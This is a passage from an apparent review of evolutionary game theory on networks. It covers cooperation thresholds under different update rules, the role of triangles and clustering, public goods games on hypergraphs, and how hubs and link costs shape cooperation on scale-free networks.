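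(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1).

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away, across the empty place. The larger t2 is, the less often they share its strategy, so t2 measures how often the cooperator bears a cost that they avoid. The cooperator receives benefits from its neighbours, one step away, while its competitors receive benefits from their own neighbours, three steps away from the cooperator. The difference t3 − t1 measures how much more often the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than its competitors' neighbours do.

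For 100 players with four links each, the coalescence times are t1 = 99, t2 = 98 and t3 = 122, so the threshold is again 98/23. The two-step time is shorter than the one-step time because a quarter of two-step walks return to their starting point, where the coalescence time is zero.

This also explains why triangles do not affect the result. The three times depend on how often a walk returns to its start within two steps, and a walk around a triangle takes three. If each player has k equal links, a walk that steps to a neighbour steps back with probability 1/k, whether or not the player's neighbours are linked to each other.

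If t3 is smaller than t1, the threshold is negative, and selection cannot favour cooperation, however large the benefit. Selection can then favour spite, in which a player bears a cost to harm others. In a group of three players who are all linked to each other, the threshold is −2, so spite spreads if the harm is more than twice the cost. In a population of 100 who are all linked to each other, the threshold is −99.

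If t1 and t3 are equal, selection favours neither cooperation nor spite. This happens on a star, where one hub is linked to many players who have no other links. Every walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer players, so one-step and three-step walks both have the hub at one end and an outer player at the other.

Small changes to a network can let cooperation evolve where it otherwise would not. When Allen and colleagues joined the hubs of two large stars with a single link, the benefit-to-cost threshold became 5/2. When they instead linked the outer players of one star in pairs, so that each pair formed a triangle with the hub, the threshold was 8. Many large stars whose hubs are all linked to one another have a threshold close to 3/2, although their players have two links on average, so the average number of links does not always set the threshold.

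Strong links between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each player has one link of strength 10 and three of strength 1, where strength sets how often two players interact and copy each other. In a large population the threshold is 169/103, or about 1.6, compared with 4 for equal links. As the strongest link gets stronger, the threshold approaches 1, where any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost can succeed. For networks where every player's links have the same total strength, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call the corresponding measure the effective degree, meaning a player's effective number of neighbours.

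Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. It was positive in 71 percent of them, and every positive threshold was above the average number of links, k. Cooperation on these networks therefore requires at least b/c > k. Networks with the same list of degrees could still have different thresholds.

### Whom a player competes with

The result depends on death-birth updating. In birth-death updating, a player is first chosen to reproduce, with a chance proportional to fitness, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection under this rule always favours defectors, however large the benefit.

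At a border between strategies, the competitors are now a cooperator and a defector who are direct neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also benefits from the cooperator it is competing with. Both therefore receive the same number of benefits, and since only the cooperator pays costs, its payoff is lower by kc. Under death-birth updating, the cooperator's competitor is two steps away and receives nothing from it directly.

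Imitation updating is an intermediate case, in which a random player either copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy, with chances proportional to fitness. The threshold rises to k + 2 because defectors at the border earn more and so tend to stay defectors.

Under the Fermi rule, a player compares itself with one neighbour, so the competitors are again adjacent. The same count gives the cooperator a deficit of kc, so cooperation has no advantage under weak selection. This fits the lattice simulations by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in which cooperators could not withstand any temptation to defect at very large noise, which has the same effect as weak selection.

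The threshold also depends on how often players update. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that on large networks where players have unequal numbers of links, the threshold is about the average number of neighbours if everyone updates equally often, and lower if better-connected players update less often.

### Groups and uncertain payoffs

Links between pairs are not enough to represent a group game on a network, so mathematicians use hypergraphs, in which one connection can join three or more players. In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026), every player belongs to k groups of the same size. If a cooperator incurs a cost c in each group and gives a benefit b to every other member, the rule is again b/c > k, where k is now the number of groups rather than neighbours.

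In the public goods game, a contributor gets part of its own contribution back. Compared with a competing defector, a cooperator in k groups pays k, gets back kr/G from its own contributions and receives another r/G from its one extra cooperating neighbour. It comes out ahead if

r > Gk/(k + 1).

With groups of three, the threshold is 3 in a well-mixed population, 2 if each player belongs to two groups, and 2.73 if each belongs to ten. It never exceeds the group size, G, however many groups each player joins, whereas the threshold in the donation game grows without limit as players gain neighbours. Sheng and colleagues confirmed their predictions with simulations of groups of two and three. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) gives the same formula for groups of any size. The formula does not carry over directly to the lattice game with groups of five, because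 neighbours on the lattice share two groups.

Clustering can matter in group games because, when each player's neighbourhood forms a group, linked neighbours meet in more groups than unlinked ones. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023) found a critical clustering coefficient for such games. The amount of social information players use when copying has opposite effects on cooperation above and below this value. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) derives the critical r for any network, including networks with groups of unequal size.

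Cooperation also depends on where players look for someone to copy. Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, let players consult a fixed number of peers in each of several groups. Cooperation did best when players sampled many groups and few peers in each. This is probably for the same reason that death-birth and birth-death updating differ, since two peers from the same group have just shared in each other's contributions.

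In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (Yu, Sheng and Wang, 2026), cooperators punish defectors only some of the time, so a defector's payoff is uncertain. A risk-averse player considering copying a defector gives extra weight to the punished outcome. On a star, where otherwise no benefit-to-cost ratio favours cooperation, the threshold becomes finite and depends only on the hub's attitude to risk. If punishment occurs half the time and removes at most a fifth of a defector's payoff, the threshold on a large star is 30 for a risk-neutral hub and 15 for a fully risk-averse one. In a large well-mixed population with the same punishment, the thresholds are 60 and 30.

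These numbers apply when punishing is free, and they rise by half at the highest punishment cost the model allows. Yu and colleagues leave out second-order free riders, since all cooperators in their model also punish.

### What weak selection leaves out

The threshold is the value of b/c above which a cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N, but it does not show how fast that chance rises as b/c increases further. One network may have a lower threshold while another helps cooperators more once b/c is well above both thresholds. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) argues that the threshold alone is not enough to compare networks.

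Allen and colleagues found the formulas highly accurate for moderately weak selection, in simulations where cooperating cost 2.5 percent of fitness, about the cost measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. No general formula or efficient algorithm can exist for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Under strong selection, cooperators and defectors can coexist on lattices for a long time, which a fixation probability cannot describe. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) notes that the patterns change with selection strength. In lattice simulations by Fu, Nowak and Hauert, cooperators survived under the Fermi rule if the benefit was large enough, whereas under weak selection no benefit would be enough with that rule. Compact clusters can protect cooperators only if payoffs affect copying so strongly that players seldom copy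 a neighbour who earned a lower payoff.

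## Local clustering and invasion by defectors

When payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom (weak selection), triangles make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma if everyone has the same number of equally strong links. When payoffs strongly affect copying, triangles matter because they change what defectors earn once there are two or three of them.

### Three defectors in one triangle

In both networks compared here, every player has four neighbours. In the first, each player belongs to two triangles that share no other player, as on the kagomé lattice. The second has no loops. Everyone cooperates except for a few defectors, and the payoffs are the usual R = 1 and S = P = 0.

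A lone defector earns 4T on either network and each of its neighbours earns 3, so one of them soon copies it. The two defectors then earn 3T each. On the loop-free network, they have six cooperating neighbours, each of which is linked to one defector and earns 3. On the network of triangles, they have five cooperating neighbours, and the one that forms a triangle with the two defectors is linked to both and earns only 2.

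At this stage the triangle helps the defectors, because that third member is easier to convert. With T = 1.2 and the Fermi rule at K = 0.5, it becomes a defector in 48 percent of its updates, against 19 percent for a cooperator with one defecting neighbor, because it compares itself with a defector twice as often and the payoff gap is larger.

Once all three members of a triangle defect, each has only two cooperating neighbours left and earns 2T. Those neighbours earn 3, which is more than 2T if T is below 1.5. When three defectors are in a row on the loop-free network, the middle one also earns 2T, but the two at the ends still earn 3T, which is more than their cooperating neighbours earn if T is above 1.

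| | Three defectors filling a triangle | Three defectors in a row, no loops |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of the defectors | 2T, 2T, 2T | 3T, 2T, 3T |
| Payoff of each cooperating neighbour | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that the next change adds a defector (T = 1.2, K = 0.5) | 23% | 63% |

Triangles don't keep the first defector out, and they speed up the conversion of a third player, but a triangle of defectors tends to shrink again. This protection is partial even at low T, because in this example the third defector completes the triangle only about 38 percent of the time. Otherwise it joins from one of the other triangles, the three defectors form a row, and the two at the ends each earn 3T, as they would without triangles.

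### Triangles of cooperators

Whether cooperators can spread among defectors also depends on whether 2T is less than 3. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, start from one triangle of cooperators in a population of defectors. Each cooperator earns 2 and each defector next to the triangle earns T, so at low noise one of these defectors soon copies a cooperator. The new cooperator earns only 1 and may soon switch back. Until it does, the remaining defector in its triangle has two cooperating neighbors and earns 2T, while the original cooperator in that triangle now earns 3. If T is below 1.5, that defector will probably switch too. The new triangle is then as stable as the first, and the process repeats, producing a growing tree of cooperating triangles.

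Branches of cooperators stop growing where two of them meet, because a defector between them can exploit cooperators from both. On the kagomé lattice the triangles form closed rings, so branches meet often. They meet less often on a random network built from the same triangles. Vukov and colleagues found that, at low noise, cooperators survived at higher temptation to defect on this network than on any other four-neighbour network they compared.

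The way the triangles connect matters. Szabó and colleagues simulated three lattices with four neighbours per player and recorded the highest T at which cooperators survive as the noise approaches zero.

| Lattice | Clustering coefficient | Highest T at vanishing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 |
| Fully linked groups of four, one outside link per player | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kagomé | 1/3 | 3/2 |

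The lattice with the highest clustering coefficient did no better than the one with no triangles. Cooperators can fill a fully linked group of four and earn 3 each, but they can't spread cooperation to other groups. If a defector in the next group copies one of them, it earns only 1, from the cooperator it copied, while its three defecting group-mates each earn T from it. They have no reason to copy it, and it is likely to go back to defecting.

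Szabó and colleagues therefore conjecture that cooperators resist temptation as noise approaches zero only where overlapping triangles span the whole network. Their first results on the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour square lattice fitted this, as did the failure of cooperation on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. They name one exception, a ring in which each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side. Overlapping triangles span that ring, yet it ends up with only cooperators or only defectors, depending on T. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks* (2007) attributes this to the ring's one-dimensional shape, which lets one uniform region expand into the other.

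The advantage of triangles also depends on low noise. Above K of about 0.4, the loop-free random graph supported cooperation at higher T than either the kagomé lattice or the random network of triangles. At these noise levels, cooperators often spread through mistakes, and loops of any length let branches of cooperators meet around a defector, who can then exploit several of them. The simulations of punishment usually set K = 0.5, just above this point.

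### The same number of links, more or fewer triangles

*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* compares lattices with random networks of the same degree to isolate the effect of triangles. The two gave similar results under every imitation rule when players had four neighbours, where the square lattice has no triangles, but differed markedly with six or eight neighbours, where the lattices do have triangles. Rewiring about 1 percent of a lattice's links, which greatly shortens the paths between distant players but keeps nearly all the triangles, hardly changed the outcome. This suggests that the triangles cause the difference.

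That comparison covers only the two ends of the range. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, tested networks in between. They began with rings and two-dimensional lattices of 1,000 to 10,000 players, all with four, six or eight neighbours. They then swapped the ends of pairs of links, which keeps everyone's degree the same, until the network had the clustering coefficient they wanted. Players used unconditional imitation, and a cooperator lost t − 1 to each defecting neighbour, where t is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. This game is harsher than the one with S = 0. Cooperators survived only for t below 2 with four neighbours, 1.5 with six and about 1.33 with eight.

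When half of the players began as cooperators, the ordered networks ended with more cooperators than the fully random ones. Networks between these extremes followed no simple pattern. On rings, rewiring a few links cut cooperation abruptly, and further rewiring partly restored it. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman explain that a cluster on a ring can grow only at its two ends, so a few rewired links are enough to stop it. Networks made from lattices also had more cooperation than networks made from rings with the same clustering coefficient, until rewiring had removed most of the starting pattern.

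When only a tenth of the players began as cooperators, cooperators died out in many runs. They now survived more often on random networks than on ordered ones, but in the runs where they survived, the ordered networks again ended with more cooperators.

A group of cooperators must be large enough to grow among defectors. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours and t = 1.1, a cooperator loses 0.1 to each neighbouring defector. Three cooperators in the corners of a two-by-two square earn 1.4 each, but a defector in the fourth corner touches all three and earns 3.3, so the group collapses. Four cooperators filling the square earn 2.5 each, while any nearby defector earns at most 2.2, so the group expands.

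On a random network, three cooperators in a row are enough to start the spread of cooperation. The middle one earns 1.4, while the defectors around the row earn 1.1 because each is linked to only one of the three. The middle player's six defecting neighbours copy it, which produces a star of nine cooperators. The star can grow further if two of its outer players happen to be linked, forming a triangle with the centre. Those two then earn 1.4 each instead of 0.3, and the defectors next to them switch. A link between two separate stars has the same effect.

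When a tenth of the players cooperate at the start, a given square of four players on the lattice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being all cooperators, so only about one in ten lattices of 1,000 players contains such a square. On the random network, about 19 players in 1,000 are cooperators with at least two cooperating neighbours. Many of these small groups still die out because other cooperators nearby raise the earnings of the defectors around them, so estimates that treat each group as isolated are too high. When half the players cooperate at the start, one square in 16 is all cooperators, and the lattice is no longer short of groups that can grow.

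Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found the same reversal when players copied a better-off neighbour with a probability that depended on payoffs. So whether triangles help cooperation depends on how many cooperators there are at the start, at least on networks where everyone has the same degree and cooperators lose something to defectors.

### Triangles around hubs

Social networks tend to have both triangles and hubs. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, grew networks with a method that controls the number of triangles. Each new player makes three links. The first is more likely to go to a player who already has many links. Each of the other two goes, with probability p, to a neighbour of that first contact, which closes a triangle, and otherwise follows the same rule as the first. Raising p from zero increased the clustering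 coefficient from about 0 to 0.65 without changing the degree distribution.

The networks had 5,000 players, with 1,000 runs per setting and a new network for each run. Each player compared their total payoff from all their games with that of one random neighbour. They copied the neighbour only if the neighbour had earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

In the most clustered networks, almost everyone cooperated up to T = 2, but cooperation collapsed to zero between T = 2 and T = 2.5. Without clustering, cooperation declined steadily from T = 1 but persisted at values of T where it had disappeared in the clustered networks. Clustering therefore helped cooperation within the usual limit of T < 2 and hurt it only at higher values.

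Assenza and colleagues explain both results by looking at which players cooperate. Hubs resist defection best (see the next section), and players with few links tend to copy the hub they depend on. In an unclustered network, these players earn little except from the hub. In a clustered one, they are also linked to one another, so they still earn something if the hub defects and don't immediately copy it.

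The disadvantage of high clustering appears at high T. In unclustered networks, defectors first take over players with few links and then spread to those with more, but nearly all players above a certain degree keep cooperating. In highly clustered networks, defectors appear among players of every degree, including hubs, as soon as they start to spread. This leaves no protected core of cooperators, so cooperation collapses abruptly.

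These results apply to networks with large differences in degree and to total payoffs. The extra triangles lie mostly around players with few links, so a clustering coefficient of 0.65 here does not mean that triangles are spread evenly, as they are on a lattice. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) reports that in clustered networks of this kind, local clusters of cooperators can sustain cooperation better than hubs can under some conditions.

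### Clustering and the majority

In the snowdrift game, where cooperators and defectors coexist without any network, clustering can work in either direction. Morita (2015), in *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, derived a formula for the share of cooperators. Let z be the number of neighbours, C the clustering coefficient and v the ratio c/(2b − c) of cost to benefit. The share is

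1/2 + A(1/2 − v), with A = [z − C(z − 1)] / [z − 2 − C(z − 1)].

In a well-mixed population the share of cooperators is 1 − v, which is the formula with A = 1. On a network A is larger and grows with C, so clustering moves the share further from one half. For four neighbours the formula gives these shares of cooperators.

| | v = 0.4 | v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 60% | 40% |
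| Network, C = 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Network, C = 0.25 | 76% | 24% |
| Network, C = 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

Clustering strengthens whichever strategy is in the majority. In a snowdrift game, the rarer strategy does well because it often meets the more common one, and it loses this advantage as clustering makes such meetings less frequent. With four neighbours and no triangles, there are two-thirds as many links between cooperators and defectors as random placement would give. At a clustering coefficient of C = 0.5, there are one-third as many. The two strategies can no longer coexist once C exceeds (z − 2)/(z − 1), where z is the number of neighbours, or 2/3 for four neighbours.

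The derivation assumes that all nodes have the same degree, payoffs are averaged over neighbours, and selection is weak, and it uses a pair approximation extended to triangles. It covers birth-death updating and a rule in which two neighbours compete directly. Morita conjectures similar formulas for death-birth and imitation updating, and these fit the simulations well. Under death-birth updating with four neighbours, cooperators stay in the majority up to v = 0.83 instead of 0.5, so clustering favours them over a wider range of v.

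The formulas matched simulations of 10,000 players on random networks, even though payoffs made up half of fitness, so selection was not weak. On lattices they worked only after Morita replaced the true clustering coefficients of 0, 0.40 and 0.43 with 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7, probably because lattices have many loops of four or more players, which the coefficient does not count. The formula also does not match the lattice simulations of Fu and colleagues, in which cooperators were fewer than in a well-mixed population, even at values of v where they would have been the majority there. Payoffs probably had a stronger effect on copying in those simulations, which would put them outside the formula's range.

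Morita concludes that clustering has no influence in the prisoner's dilemma. Under death-birth updating, everyone ends up cooperating if b/c is above z and defecting if it is below, so there is no stable mixture of the two for clustering to change. This argument is weakened by its reliance on the standard pair approximation, which ignores triangles. The exact threshold for networks with equal degrees supports the same conclusion, but both results assume weak selection. In the low-noise simulations on the kagomé lattice, by contrast, cooperators and defectors coexist in the prisoner's dilemma, and triangles determine how high the temptation to defect can be before cooperators die out.

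When degrees are unequal, clustering can be associated with worse outcomes for cooperators even under weak selection. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, examined every connected network of six players under death-birth updating. Networks with more triangles were less favourable to cooperation, even after controlling for the average number of links. Since triangles make no difference when degrees are equal, the effect must come from networks with unequal degrees. However, six-player networks are very small, and selection could favour cooperation in only 17 percent of the cases. In random networks of 15 players, it could do so in nearly all cases unless the networks were very dense.

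### Groups that link players who are not neighbours

In the public goods game, two neighbours of the same player both take part in that player's group, even if they have no link to each other. All three therefore affect one another's payoffs, as they would in a triangle, but players still copy only their neighbours.

Szolnoki and colleagues tested whether these indirect links could replace real triangles by looking at the response to noise, where triangles make the clearest difference in games between pairs. On the square lattice, which has no triangles, cooperators need some noise when they play in pairs but do best with almost none in groups of five. The same change appeared in groups of four on the honeycomb lattice, which also has no triangles. On the triangular lattice, less noise was better both in pairs and in groups of seven, although playing in groups changed the required r.

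In group games, triangles therefore no longer determine how cooperators respond to noise, but they can still change the r that cooperators need. In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su calculated this threshold under weak selection for networks of 100 players with about four links each. They started with a ring full of triangles and rewired more and more of its links at random. The required r rose as the triangles disappeared, but the effect was notable only under death-birth updating.

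They explain this by distance. In the group game, a player's payoff depends on players two steps away. Its competitors are also two steps away under death-birth updating, but under pairwise comparison a player compares itself with one neighbour.

On a star network, linking the outer players can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the update rule. Cooperation on a large star needs r above 4 under every rule tested. If the outer players are linked in pairs, so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub, the threshold falls to 27/8 (about 3.4) under death-birth updating but rises to 21/4 (about 5.3) under pairwise comparison. The new links also increase the number of neighbours and the group sizes, so triangles may not account for the whole change.

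*Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (Rao and Huang, 2026) examines how triangles affect groups whose rewards grow faster than their contributions. Rao and Huang grew networks by having each newcomer complete a triangle with a random existing link. Neighbours played in pairs, and players also played in groups of three. In one version these groups were the network's triangles, and in the other each group was three players chosen at random. Both versions had the same pairwise links and the same number of groups, so any difference had to come from where the groups were placed. Players averaged their payoffs and copied strategies by the Fermi rule with K = 1.

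When each extra cooperator added less than the last to the group's return, groups on triangles behaved like groups placed at random, although their results varied more between runs. When each extra cooperator added more than the last and r was near the point where cooperation takes off, groups placed at random ended with nearly full cooperation or nearly none, while groups on triangles ended at many levels in between, with different players cooperating in different runs.

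Rao and Huang then chose which players cooperated at the start and ran each setting 1,000 times. When 10 to 20 percent of players started as cooperators, cooperation almost always died out in random groups. It survived far more often on triangles, especially when the first cooperators were the players who belonged to the most groups. When 30 to 50 percent started as cooperators, cooperation increasingly spread to more than 85 percent of the population in random groups. This remained rare on triangles, because the returns from a fully cooperating group stayed within its neighbourhood.

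Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found the reverse for games between pairs, where cooperation did better on the random network when the starting share of cooperators was small and better on the lattice when it was large. The smallest group of cooperators able to grow was larger on the lattice than on the random network. In groups of three with increasing returns, overlapping triangles keep small clusters of cooperators alive, while a random arrangement scatters the support they need.

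The intermediate outcomes may not be permanent. Most runs lasted 150,000 single updates, or about 300 per player in a network of 500, the smaller of the two sizes Rao and Huang report. Lattice simulations often run much longer. The intermediate outcomes do depend on the triangles, though. When Rao and Huang moved 5 percent of the groups to random players, the spread of outcomes stayed broad, but when they moved 20 percent, most of the split between high and low cooperation returned.

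## Scale-free networks and the role of hubs

Everyone on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, so cooperators can protect one another only by staying close together. A scale-free network also has hubs, and a hub with fifty links collects fifty payoffs per round while most players collect two or three. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperators dominated on networks grown by the Barabási-Albert method in both the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma, across the whole parameter range of both.

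Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, soon repeated the prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, who averaged four links each. Using Santos and Pacheco's copying rule, they also found that cooperators dominated at every T from 1 to 2. On Segovia-Martin's lattice, where players copied their best neighbour, cooperation had almost vanished by T = 1.67. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) then compared networks with small and large differences in degree. In every dilemma they studied, cooperation increased with these differences.

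### Why a cooperating hub keeps its income

In these simulations, players add up the payoffs from all their links and may copy a random neighbour who earned more. The probability of copying is the difference in payoff divided by T times the larger of the two players' degrees. This division keeps the probability below 1. Assenza and colleagues point out that it also slows the spread of strategies to and from hubs.

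Suppose a hub has ten links and T = 1.5. Two lead to other hubs, which cooperate and earn 8 each. The other eight lead to players with no other links, four of whom cooperate.

If the hub cooperates, it earns 1 from each of its six cooperating neighbours. A small neighbour who defects earns 1.5 and copies the hub with probability (6 − 1.5)/15, or 30 percent. Every neighbour who switches adds 1 to the hub's payoff, which makes the remaining defectors more likely to switch. The hub does not copy any small neighbour, because none of them earns more than 1.5.

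If the hub defects, it earns 9, and its cooperating small neighbours earn nothing. They copy the hub with probability 60 percent. Defection therefore spreads faster than cooperation did, but each neighbour who switches reduces the hub's payoff by 1.5. When all eight small neighbours defect, the hub can exploit only the two other hubs.

| | Hub cooperates | Hub defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's payoff while four small neighbours cooperate | 6 | 9 |
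| Chance per round that a small neighbour with the other strategy copies the hub | 30% | 60% |
| Hub's payoff once all eight small neighbours have copied it | 10 | 3 |

The impoverished hub now earns less than the two cooperating hubs. In each round it has a 2 in 10 chance of comparing itself with one of them and then a 1 in 3 chance of copying, so it switches to cooperation after about 15 rounds on average. It then earns 2, slightly more than the 1.5 that its defecting neighbours get from it. These neighbours start to copy it, and its payoff climbs towards 10.

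Without the other two hubs, the defecting hub would keep defecting. Once all its neighbours had copied it, it would earn nothing, but none of them would earn more, and no cooperator would be left to copy. Links between hubs therefore matter. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, notes that hubs in Barabási-Albert networks tend to be linked to one another, so cooperating hubs form loose clusters. Networks with the same kind of degree distribution but random links also help cooperators, though less. In the weak-selection calculations, too, a single star never favoured cooperation, but two stars with linked hubs did.

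Assenza and colleagues found that players of intermediate degree cooperated least often. Many players with the fewest links are connected only to hubs, which cut them off from the rest of the network, so they copy the hub's strategy and keep it.

### When more links do not bring more income

A hub in this model succeeds largely because it plays more games. A mediocre strategy played fifty times earns more than a good one played twice, and the neighbours copy the hub's strategy, whatever it is. Several researchers have therefore asked how much of the effect remains when having more links does not in itself raise a player's payoff.

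One test is to divide each player's payoff by their number of links. Another is to charge players for every link, whether they cooperate or defect. The table applies both tests to the hub with ten links and six cooperating neighbours.

| How payoffs count | Cooperating hub | Small cooperator | Small defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up over links | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Divided by number of links | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
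| Added up, charge of 0.5 per link | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Added up, charge of 1 per link | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |

With averaged payoffs, the cooperating hub earns the least. Even if all its neighbours cooperated, it would earn only 1. A defector with few neighbours and a payoff of 1.5 would therefore never copy the hub, but the hub would copy the defector.

Wu and colleagues ran their network of 10,000 players with averaged payoffs under three copying rules. When players copied a random better-off neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, cooperators nearly disappeared above T = 1.4. Summing the payoffs instead, with everything else unchanged, reproduced Santos and Pacheco's result. With averaged payoffs, cooperation also fell quickly as T rose when players copied their best neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators died out above a certain T, which was lower when there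 was more noise. A random regular graph with four links per player gave broadly similar results under all three rules, so hubs gave cooperators no clear advantage when payoffs were averaged.

Masuda subtracted an amount h from both players' payoffs for each link in every round, to represent the effort of building and maintaining contacts. The networks had 5,000 players with eight links on average, and Masuda compared them with a random regular graph in which every player had exactly eight.

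Charging each player h per link made no difference on the random regular graph, where every player has eight links and loses 8h, so the differences between payoffs stay the same. On the scale-free network, a hub with 100 links loses 100h while a player with four links loses 4h, so the charge changes how the players' payoffs rank.

When the cost per link, h, was below 0.24, payoffs rose with the number of links and the scale-free network kept its advantage. At higher h, payoffs fell with the number of links. The scale-free network had more cooperators than the random graph only for T up to 1.4 at h = 0.3 and up to 1.1 at h = 0.6, and it had no advantage at h = 1. Masuda also found that at low h, players with few links changed strategy more often than hubs because they were copying the hubs, while at higher h the hubs changed more often.

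Charges above about 2 produced a misleading result. Players with few links lost the least, so nobody copied the hubs, and in some runs these players kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda measured cooperation after 5,000 rounds, when about half the population still cooperated because half had started that way. The scale-free network again seemed to support more cooperation than the random graph only because it had not yet settled. People who lost on every link would presumably cut their links, which the model does not allow.

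In the snowdrift game, scale-free networks similarly had more cooperators only when h was near zero or negative. The advantage disappeared at about h = 1, although cooperation fell less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Masuda's result also affects how to read the usual payoffs R = 1 and S = P = 0. On a lattice, setting the payoff for mutual defection to zero is harmless, because adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the comparisons between players unchanged. On a scale-free network, it means assuming that nobody ever loses by having another link, and the strong results of 2005 depend on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for traders who profit from each extra customer, but less so for friendships that take up time or conflicts that people cannot avoid. Masuda suggests that taking part may bring a loss in environmental problems and political conflicts.

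### An abrupt collapse at a critical link cost

*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (Miękisz et al., 2025) examines how the advantage disappears as the link cost h rises. The simulations had 10,000 players with four links on average, and h was deducted from a player's payoff for every link. Players copied others by the Fermi rule with very little noise (K = 0.01), but in one update out of a thousand, the player switched to the opposite strategy regardless of payoffs. Every run started with half the players cooperating, and measurement began after 100,000 rounds.

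At T = 1.1, nearly everyone cooperated while the link cost was low. At a link cost of about 0.58, cooperation dropped abruptly to a much lower level, where cooperators and defectors coexisted. For higher T, the drop came at a lower link cost. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2023) had already reported a similar abrupt drop in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*.

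Near the critical cost, the population switched back and forth between near-full cooperation and the mixture. Both states can last for a while because of how much hubs earn. A cooperating hub with 100 links earns 100 × (p − h), where p is the share of its neighbours who cooperate. At h = 0.58, it earns 42 if all of them cooperate, far more than any small player could. If only half cooperate, it earns −8, which is less than a small player with a few links would earn, so the hub is likely to copy a small player.

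A hub that defects by mistake can start the change. If the hub with 100 cooperating neighbours does so, its payoff rises from 42 to 52, and its neighbours begin to copy it. Once half of them defect, its payoff is −3. Cooperators may then recover, as they do when each link subtracts little from a player's payoff. In those runs, cooperation fell at first, when some hubs defected, and then climbed back to nearly 100 percent.

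Small magnets switch in a similar way, flipping between pointing up and pointing down, but larger magnets take longer to flip. Miękisz and colleagues found that the time before a switch did not grow with the number of players, which they attribute to the hubs. A player updates about once per round and makes a random switch once in a thousand updates, so any particular hub defects by accident about once in 1,000 rounds, regardless of population size. However, larger populations switched back and forth over a narrower range of link costs.

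The same study calculated the critical cost by pair approximation, which gave 0.590, close to the 0.58 found in simulations. The method was less accurate above the critical cost, where it predicted almost total defection but the simulations showed a mixture. It also worked less well at higher T.

Masuda's simulations give a similar figure for T = 1.1, where the scale-free network lost its advantage at a link cost of roughly 0.6. The two models differ in average degree and copying rule, so the agreement suggests that the limit does not depend closely on either. A link cost of 0.58 is more than half of what two cooperators earn from each other, so hubs can help cooperators at T = 1.1 even when link costs are fairly high. At higher T, a much smaller link cost removes the benefit.

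### What a hub contributes in a group game

In the public goods game, a hub belongs to many groups. A cooperating hub can either contribute 1 to each group or divide a single contribution of 1 among them all. Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues call the first a fixed cost per game and the second a fixed cost per individual in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010). On a network where everyone has the same number of links, dividing the contribution only changes the scale of all payoffs. On a scale-free network, it changes the balance of payoffs between hubs and players with few links.

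In a network where a hub is linked to nine small players who have no other links, the hub belongs to ten groups, one with all ten players and nine pairs. Each small player belongs to two groups. With a cost of 1 per game, a cooperating hub pays 10 in total and a cooperating small player pays 2. With a cost of 1 per player, each pays 1 in total, so the hub puts 0.1 into each of its groups and a small player puts 0.5 into each.

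| | Cost of 1 per game | Cost of 1 per player |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's payoff if all ten cooperate | 5 | 3.74 |
| Hub's payoff if it defects and the rest cooperate | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| What the hub gains by defecting | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Cooperating neighbours a cooperating hub needs to earn more than a defecting neighbour | 6 | 2 |

When the hub contributes only once in total, it gives up little by cooperating and still collects from all ten groups. It then needs only two cooperating neighbours out of nine to earn more than the defectors around it, who begin to copy it. When it contributes to every group, it needs six cooperating neighbours.

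Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2008) compared a cost per game with a cost per player on networks with an average of four links. According to Halliday's commentary on their paper, *Diversity and Cooperation* (2008), cooperation took off at a much lower r on the scale-free network than on regular networks under the cost per player, but at a similar r under the cost per game. The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) likewise reports a strong benefit under the cost per player and a weaker one under the cost per game.

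Like the prisoner's dilemma studies, the 2008 paper explains what happens to defecting hubs by describing defectors as "victims of their own success". They turn their neighbours into defectors and so reduce their own income.

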